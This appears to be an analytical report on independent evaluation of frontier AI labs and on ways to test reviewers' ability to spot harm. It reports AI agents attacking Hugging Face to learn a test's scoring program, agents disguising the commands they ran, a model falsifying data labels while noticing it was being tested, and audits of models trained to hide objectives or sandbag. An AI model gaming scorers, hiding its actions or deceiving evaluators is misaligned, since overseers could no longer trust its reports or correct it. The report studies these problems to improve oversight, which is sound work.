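METR had much more help from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's reports on sabotage, meaning actions by a model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It published the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in October 2025. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the full text of its report, including five passages it kept from the public, shared a draft of an internal team's critique, and answered more than two dozen questions.

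Anthropic's answers gave METR information that was not in the public report, which eased some of its concerns and raised others. METR had objected that there was too little information about whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic explained how it had scanned the training tasks and said its staff had done a basic check of the 4% on which the scan failed. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

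METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found the reasoning less convincing. It was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would catch a model that was hiding its aims, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. It also objected that the main evidence about the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

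Access alone would not have produced these objections, because anyone could read about the survey and think it sounded reasonable. Barrett and colleagues made similar points about DeepMind. The two skilled teams had very different access, but both doubted that a model's behaviour in tests shows what it would do elsewhere. This suggests that skilled reviewers can find some of the most important weaknesses from a public document, if the company publishes enough detail.

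METR again criticised survey evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. An omission like this is harder to catch than a weak argument because there is no incorrect sentence for a reviewer to notice.

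The Opus 4.6 review came after the model's release, so it could improve later reports but could not influence the initial release decision. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR again had high access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. When so much of the evidence is secret, readers have to rely much more on the reviewers' skill and honesty. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

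### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and excluded the earlier incidents and its own response. They were supposed to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

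The extra visits improved the work. On the second, the investigators cleared up questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and on the third they received a more complete set of records. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, came from an agent's name. Although they were experts with unredacted records, they had thought for more than two weeks after first arriving that this basic term meant a phase of a project.

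The three investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't read all of that in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for its models, and unusually high usage limits so that the investigators could analyse the data quickly. OpenAI's own models therefore presumably did much of the reading. If those models tend to overlook the same misbehaviour that related models engage in, the investigators' independence won't correct the error. Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

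The investigators found that the agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore have left much of the motive in place.

METR took no payment apart from the credits, but a reviewer who works only by invitation still has a reason to be tactful, as the auditors in Gujarat did. In a footnote, METR's investigators disclosed that they had known their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone.

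METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had even less time with OpenAI's Astra. In three days of testing a near-final version, it found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples. Given this awareness and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo's expertise kept it from reporting the drop as a 200-fold improvement, but it would have needed more time or better access to judge the model's alignment.

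### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations.

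| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
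| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

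Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public. The committee would have the power to act on the finding, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

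*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

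Critics object mainly to the limits on access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where staff talk. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". Similarly, METR learned about flawed experiments and a misread name only from contact with the companies.

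OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Still, a company can reasonably start with a narrow trial when outsiders will see its most valuable secrets.

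These complaints are mostly about *i*, the chance that the evidence reaches the reviewers. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but still calls the four organisations good picks. At this stage, better access would probably improve their work more than training in testing models.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides less independent assurance than the other assessors because it has been a takeover target and reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

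OpenAI also wants a say in when findings are published. In September it published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before the findings come out, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because outsiders may need to know that before the model is released.

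The assessors' authority may be the weakest part of the arrangement. The terms Transluce lists do not include the power to delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements. Evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should also not own stock in the company they evaluate.

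Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian report on the announcement (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

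As written, these terms are more generous than Transluce's or Apollo's. They also allow redactions in narrower categories than the terms of METR's October assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's next reports should show whether this leaves more of the evidence public.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This could relieve the shortage of skilled evaluators. But Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those clients trusting AI products. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

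Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she was partly describing what her own company might offer. Her point about repeatable tests is still good, because they let a second team check the first team's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

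### What new state laws require

All these arrangements are voluntary, and several US states have begun to write rules for outside reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the new laws, three of which differ in who must use a reviewer and who chooses one:

- California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency for official status as independent verifiers. They must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The law doesn't require any developer to use them.
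- Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Qualified professionals must carry it out, and it concerns catastrophic risk.
- Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which the state can choose up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against standards that the state sets.

California's law distinguishes competence from independence most clearly. An organisation applying for approval seems to need both, so an honest but unskilled one should fail, as should a skilled one that is too close to developers. This fits the evidence from internal auditing, where neither quality was enough alone. But a developer that dislikes the approved organisations can choose not to hire any of them.

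Illinois creates a demand for outside audits that California lacks. Those audits could still repeat the problem seen in the Gujarat trial if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Connecticut's approach looks closest to the version that worked in that trial, because the state picks the reviewers and sets the standards, but a pilot with five organisations won't reach many systems. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further and require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

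Officials enforcing these laws can check who owns shares in a developer, but they will have to judge reviewers' expertise largely from CVs and descriptions of methods until someone tests whether reviewers can find known flaws.

### A small pool of experts

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated OpenAI's incident and now has assessors inside both companies. Apollo has tested models from OpenAI and Meta. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on situational awareness whose authors include Meinke, Mikita Balesni and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. Balesni was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. People in this small field often review the work of former co-authors.

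These ties are partly a by-product of expertise. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, and it now has to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. Apollo knows what to look for from that earlier work, but it may also be slower to doubt methods it helped test.

Shared training can also give reviewers the same blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 60% of harms. Together they recognise 84% if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they miss exactly the same harms. Replacing the second with a safety engineer who recognises only 40%, but whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would bring the pair to 76%. A company that already has two groups of alignment researchers may therefore gain more from an aviation engineer than from a third group, even if the engineer knows much less about AI.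 Barrett and colleagues' team had a similar mix of backgrounds, and its CrowdStrike example came from outside AI.

Kalkar and colleagues think the shared outlook of people in the field also narrows what they examine. Current plans for independent verification concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks, while everyday harms depend more on how a particular business uses a model. A team that is excellent at detecting scheming models might pay little attention to a chatbot that flatters lonely people.

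The number of reviewers needed is modest. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months. If ten developers each needed three assessments of that size a year, the work would occupy about 60 people full-time. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost $60 million, or 15% of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. Money should therefore be less of an obstacle than finding 60 qualified people whom the developers don't already employ.

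## How to test whether reviewers can recognise harm

A company or regulator that picks reviewers by their CVs assumes that people with better credentials notice more. Medical journals have had reason to check this assumption, because they rely on outside researchers to find faults in papers.

### What credentials and approval rates leave out

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at a leading emergency medicine journal with the marks that editors gave their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded study did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked at university hospitals or were within ten years of finishing their training did somewhat better, and those who had served on an IRB did slightly worse. Even with all this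 information, a statistical model distinguished acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones hardly better than chance.

The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly got low marks, so credentials might be more informative among unscreened reviewers. Editors also marked the general quality of a review rather than the number of errors the reviewer caught. Even so, the study gives a company little reason to prefer a senior professor to a capable younger colleague.

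Approval rates don't show whether a board can recognise harm, although they look objective, and attendance records show even less. Suppose 2% of submissions are harmful, and a board flags 60% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 11% of all submissions. A board that flagged 11% of submissions at random would have the same approval rate, but it would catch only 11% of the harmful ones.

To measure detection, somebody has to know the right answer before the reviewers see the case.

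### Planted errors in journal papers

The simplest way to know what reviewers should find is to plant flaws in the material they review. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. On average, the 221 who replied commented on two of the eight.

A larger test at the BMJ had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers three papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

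The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

The BMJ reviewers were in a trial of training, which helped only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports one comparison in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. ReimagineReview, a registry of peer review experiments, reports that the benefit in the BMJ trial had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. All the test papers were flawed, so the trial can't show whether the trained reviewers had better judgement or had just become harsher.

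These detection rates may understate how many flaws a safety board would find. A journal reviewer who finds one fatal error has little reason to list eight more. Journal reviewers also work alone, while a board can combine what its members notice. If each member independently finds 30% of flaws, two members together find 51% and five find 83%. Real boards would gain less, because members tend to miss the same flaws.

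An AI company could run the same kind of test by planting flaws in copies of an old safety report. In some copies, a hacking test might give the model too little time, or a conclusion might go further than its evidence. Other copies should leave out a result that reviewers need. The boards that approved the Johns Hopkins asthma study and the fictitious surgical gel both failed to insist on missing evidence, and a test with only visible mistakes would not reveal that weakness. Reviewers should also receive some sound reports, so that the test can measure false alarms.

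### Test cases hidden in routine work

People who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than usual. In a 1977 national study, American forensic laboratories received some samples openly labelled as tests and others disguised as ordinary evidence. They made more false matches and missed more true matches on the disguised samples (described in Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

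The Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped disguised test cases into its laboratory's work since 2015. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect and an offence, prepare evidence with a known answer, and send it in through the police property room. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names. By 2018 the center aimed for test cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework.

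The test cases have to look like real ones. Analysts identified some early tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Anyone who correctly spots a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. By the end of 2018, analysts had spotted 51 of the 901 completed test cases.

The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory. If every case was a fair test, the true error rate is probably below about 0.4%. But the rating covered the analysis more than the handling of the case. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. The laboratory then added another check, which it might not have thought to do with open tests alone.

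The rating also depends on what counts as an error. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report that Houston's examiners never wrongly matched bullets or cartridge cases to each other or wrongly ruled out a match. However, the examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches, and the laboratory counts that answer as satisfactory. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so many of these answers were probably reasonable.

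A safety board can avoid mistakes on a test by asking for more information about everything. The people running the test should therefore decide beforehand which requests count. If the planted flaw is a lack of monitoring, asking who will monitor the model overnight should earn credit, but asking for "further detail on risks" should not.

Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for AI evaluators, hidden in routine work by accredited outside providers where feasible. Hidden tests would show whether evaluators use their skills on an ordinary day, but they are harder to arrange than in forensics. If a company's review body handles 40 submissions a year, a 5% test rate means two tests a year, so collecting 20 results would take a decade. Houston's toxicology section alone was getting 14 tests a month in 2018. Reviewers would also recognise a fake frontier model, because they know which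 models their company is training.

Smaller, more frequent decisions are easier to imitate. Testers could fake a request to give a model internet access, or an alert from a test environment. One realistic fake alert a fortnight would give a team like OpenAI's on-call responders 26 results a year. Those results would help show whether the responders' advice to let the hacking test continue in June 2026 was an isolated mistake. Somebody outside the team would have to be ready to step in before a fake alert shut down real research or a planted file led to a real release.

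Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies in 2018, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff. An AI company could easily afford that, but its executives might be more reluctant to let someone deceive their senior colleagues and record who was fooled.

### Searching for a flaw hidden in a model

Reviewers who test models themselves need a different exercise. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training was scored and to conceal that aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate, since the result fits any true rate from about 19%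 to 99%.

Exercises like this take up a lot of experts' time, and nobody can be tested on the same model again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They gave it 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 bad habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit the habit when asked. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

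The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. Results also depended heavily on the models' training. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest. Because a detection rate depends on the test set as well as the auditor, a company that reports one should explain how hard the flaws in its test were to find.

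The agent sometimes had the evidence and failed to understand it. Summaries of one model's conversations described the model becoming more and more enthusiastic, but the agent misread this as flattery. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so this is a fairly pure example of a detection failure. It doesn't show how often human reviewers fail this way.

The benchmark's scoring is generous because it allows ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. All 56 models had a planted habit, so the benchmark can't provide a false alarm rate for harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team reviewed five models, three of them harmless. At first the team classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models.

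Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that, on average, 71 human auditors made a generative AI system fail in the intended way on 4.0% of attempts without AI help and 14.2% with it. But 35 of them never succeeded, even with help. A company that knew only the average might put three of those 35 on the same team.

The most complete design of this kind comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients, in each of 24 models and left the other eight clean. They set the scoring rules in advance. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, examined each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of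 its 72 attempts on the flawed models.

It also raised many other concerns. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described something that was in the model but too small to pass the preset threshold. About 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The false alarm rate therefore depends partly on how serious a problem has to be before it counts. A simple program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, which suggests that companies should automate checks for familiar flaws and save their reviewers' time for less familiar ones.

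### How much a test score can show

A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted flaws has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so she might miss most flaws or catch four in five. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side takes roughly 90 flaws. A tester needs about 80 independent results from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that finds 60% of flaws from one that finds 80%.

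If five reviewers are given the same 20 flaws, their 100 answers are not independent, because most reviewers will miss an obscure flaw. Liu and Yang allowed for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts on each case and ρ is how strongly those attempts agree. With five reviewers and a ρ of 0.3, 100 answers count as about 45 independent ones. For the stroke models, treating all 72 attempts as independent would give an interval of about 88% to 99%, but the corrected interval is 80% to 99%.

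The usefulness of a flag depends on how rare harm is. If 20 of 1,000 submissions are harmful, a board with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 flags, or about 11%, are right. The same board's flags would be right about 86% of the time in a seeded test where half the files were flawed, but that rate would not carry over to ordinary work.

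A board can be worth having even if only 11% of its flags are right. If an expert needs two days to check each flag, checking them all takes 220 days and exposes 12 harmful submissions. That time is well spent if even one of those submissions would have killed people. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would save most of the time and raise the share of correct flags to about 38%. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase that share only to 16%, but it would catch six more harmful submissions.

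Sound files deserve as much attention as flawed ones when designing a test. A board that flags two of 20 sound files has a measured false alarm rate of 10%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. At the lower end of that interval, about half of the board's flags in the example would be right, compared with only about 4% at the upper end. Twenty sound files are therefore too few to show whether executives should take the board's warnings seriously.

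### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

Forecasts avoid the need to plant anything. Reviewers state how likely an event is, and someone later compares their answers with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which began in weather forecasting in 1950:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

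The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes, so reviewers get the best expected score by saying what they believe. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who believes a risk is 20% can expect to score 0.16 if she says so and 0.20 if she says zero.

Experts often do badly on this measure. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of 740 new trials to predict the outcomes of their own trials, in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. Their predictions of the main result scored 0.25 on average, no better than always saying 50%. On average, they gave their trials a 60% chance of success, and 43% succeeded. They were much further off about finishing on time, predicting a 72% chance on average when only 13% did.

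The trial leaders' probabilities were too high, but a board could still use such forecasts to decide which trials to examine first. When one trial succeeded and another failed, the leader of the successful one had been more confident about 76% of the time. Only 17% of the leaders the researchers contacted took part, so the others may have been better or worse at forecasting.

The trial leaders were predicting their own success, so their optimism might have come as much from their interest in the result as from poor judgement. An earlier study, *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), mostly removed that interest by asking cancer researchers to predict whether other laboratories would be able to repeat published experiments. The average score was 0.40, and specialists in a study's topic did somewhat worse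 than other experts. However, only five results were available, all of them failures, so anyone who consistently predicted failure would have scored well.

Cancer doctors did better with a more familiar question. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, they estimated how long 102 patients with incurable cancer would live, and half of the patients lived at least as long as estimated. The estimates for individual patients were imprecise but not systematically too hopeful.

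Feedback may explain the difference, since oncologists eventually learn how long their patients lived, while safety reviewers seldom learn whether a risk they accepted was real. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier psychological research to argue that expert intuition is reliable where events follow regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. Forum AI, the company behind the paper, turns expert judgement into automated evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in people valuing experts. But it doesn't choose experts on reputation alone, since candidates for its panels first have to work through cases that have already been scored.

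Forecast scoring works poorly for rare disasters. In the example with 20 harmful submissions in 1,000, a reviewer who knows nothing about the files and says 2% every time scores 0.0196. A reviewer who spots 60% of the harmful ones, and attaches the correct probability to each flag, scores 0.0186. Telling them apart would take a very long time. A missed harm and an equally confident false alarm also receive the same penalty, although the first may kill people and the second may delay a product.

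Reviewers should forecast common events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. They can also usually learn these outcomes whatever the board decides. By contrast, if a board predicts that a release will cause a disaster and the company cancels the release, nobody finds out whether the board was right.

### Separating lack of skill from lack of freedom

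A low score on any of these tests could mean that reviewers lack skill or that they are not free to use it. Comparing insiders with outsiders doesn't show which is true, because outsiders are usually less dependent on the company and less familiar with its systems. A better experiment would give all reviewers the same files and the same amount of time, and vary one condition at a time.

Reviewers would send their private judgements to an outside body, with a bonus for accuracy, before they discuss the file or write an official report. The difference between the private and official answers would show how much they keep to themselves. But bias can affect private judgements, as it did among the paid advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments. To measure this bias, the testers would label the same file with the company's name for a randomly chosen half of the internal reviewers and with a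 competitor's name for the rest.

Suppose such an experiment had these results:

| Who judged the files, and how | Flaws found per 100 |
|---|---|
| Insiders in private, competitor's name on the file | 60 |
| Insiders in private, own company's name on the file | 45 |
| Insiders in signed official reports, own company's name | 30 |
| Outsiders in private | 40 |

The insiders are the more skilled group, but bias makes them miss 15 flaws, and they don't report another 15 that they recognise. If the bias and silence continued, training that raised their underlying skill from 60 to 70 would add only about five flaws to their official reports, while getting them to report everything they already recognise would add 15. If they had instead found 30 flaws under every condition while the outsiders found 55, the company would need better reviewers, and protecting the existing ones would achieve little.

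Letting some insiders report anonymously would help explain the silence. If anonymous reports listed 42 flaws instead of 30, fear of being identified would probably explain the difference. If they still listed 30, members might be going along with the group or might expect leadership to ignore them. At Godlee's journal, signing made no significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers reported, but those reviewers did not work for the people whose paper they were judging, so they had less to lose by signing than employees do.

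This experiment has practical problems. Insiders may recognise their own company's model under a competitor's name, so the files would have to describe invented systems. Anonymous answers would be easy to trace on a board of five where everyone knows who understands virology. People who know that a study is about honesty will probably be honest, so the official reports would have to come from disguised tests.

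The test would also need a lot of data. An 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from 45% takes about 170 independent judgements under each condition. Ten reviewers would each have to read more than 17 files, because they tend to miss the same flaws and so their judgements aren't fully independent. Few companies have that many reviewers to spare, but several companies could use the same files and pool the results. An outside body should choose the flaws, since a company that sets its own test could make it easy.

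### What planted flaws cannot test

Testers can plant only the flaws they can imagine, so a board could find 95% of the planted flaws and still miss every example of a new kind of harm. The risk is greater when testers and reviewers come from the same small field and overlook the same things. Before 2026, somebody writing a test about hacking evaluations might well have planted a weak password, but probably would not have included agents that set up their own message board.

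Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a narrow habit into a model can leave clearer traces than a problem that develops more diffusely. A high score on models with planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would notice unintended misbehaviour.

Testers can check whether reviewers have habits that limit unforeseen harm, such as asking for a gap between the first volunteers' doses in a trial of a drug like TGN1412. A test file could describe a product with no known danger and a plan to release it to everyone on one day, with no way to withdraw it. Reviewers would earn credit for asking for a gradual release, even if they couldn't name anything that might go wrong.

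Real incidents test reviewers' imagination better, because no tester had to invent them. Reviewers would get the file as it stood before the incident, along with similar files from projects that went well. This works only if they haven't heard what happened, so a company that publishes its incidents quickly uses up its best test material. Before publication, another company's reviewers could read the original test plan under a confidentiality agreement and write down what worries them.

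## How to build reviewers' ability

A company can test its reviewers with planted flaws to see how many they miss, but the remedy depends on which ones they miss. If no one on a review body understands live computer systems, the body needs such a person more than it needs a general course on risk.

Suppose a company wants to give all 2,000 staff a new AI agent that can read email and files, browse the web, write code and change systems that customers rely on. The review body has five members: the head of security, an alignment researcher, a privacy lawyer, a product executive and a virologist, who joined because the body mostly judges models before public release.

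### Matching harms to expertise

The members can start by listing the ways the agent might do harm, what a reviewer would need to know to foresee each one, and which of them has that knowledge.

| Possible harm | Knowledge needed | Member who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden on a web page tricks the agent into sending out confidential files | Computer security | Head of security |
| The agent gets round a restriction to finish a long task | How AI models misbehave | Alignment researcher |
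| The agent shows one employee another's salary or medical records | Privacy law, and where the company keeps its records | Lawyer, for the law only |
| A faulty change takes down a service that hospitals use | Running large live systems | Nobody |
| Staff stop checking the agent's work after a few good weeks | How people behave around automation | Nobody |
| A blind employee's screen reader skips the agent's warnings | Accessibility | Nobody |

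Three rows have nobody and a fourth is half covered. The virologist, perhaps the most distinguished scientist on the body, isn't needed for any of them. The last column should reflect members' recent work, not their job titles. If the head of security last ran a live system ten years ago, the fourth row is still empty.

Members can list only the harms they think of, so the table will probably omit any they don't know about. Lists written by others can help. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for research ethics boards, has headings for human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and consent. The table has nothing about fairness, yet once every manager has the agent, somebody will ask it to rank job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues use the same example to argue that the need for outside review depends on the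 use, since the same model may need it for screening applicants but not for drafting emails.

Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluation teams to include people who can interview users and design controlled experiments, and sometimes people who know the place where a system will operate. They cite Waters's proposal to include people with disabilities in the teams that try to make a system fail. The company could fill the accessibility gap cheaply by paying a blind employee to try the agent for an afternoon.

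Even a good table will leave something out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff began to use it, it failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions before restoring limited use. The review body in the example could let 50 people use the agent for a month before it decides about the other 1,950. A trial like this makes up for some missing expertise, but only if at least one reviewer can tell from the agent's records that something odd has happened.

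### Four ways to fill a gap

Bruce Gordon chairs the five ethics boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, which have 10 to 25 members each. In Kusterbeck's *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (2026), he reckons that a board with a member for every conceivable topic would have 147. A company that lacks an expert in live systems has four main choices.

| Option | Speed | Cost | Depth | Effect on independence |
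|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent expert | Slow to hire, then immediate | A full salary | Knows the company's systems well | Depends on the company for a career |
| Consultant on call | Days, if members know whom to call | A fee for each case | Deep in the subject, shallow on the company | Fewer ties, but may want repeat work |
| Board assembled for each case | Days or weeks | Members' time, plus someone to organise it | Fits the case closely | Whoever picks the members can influence the result |
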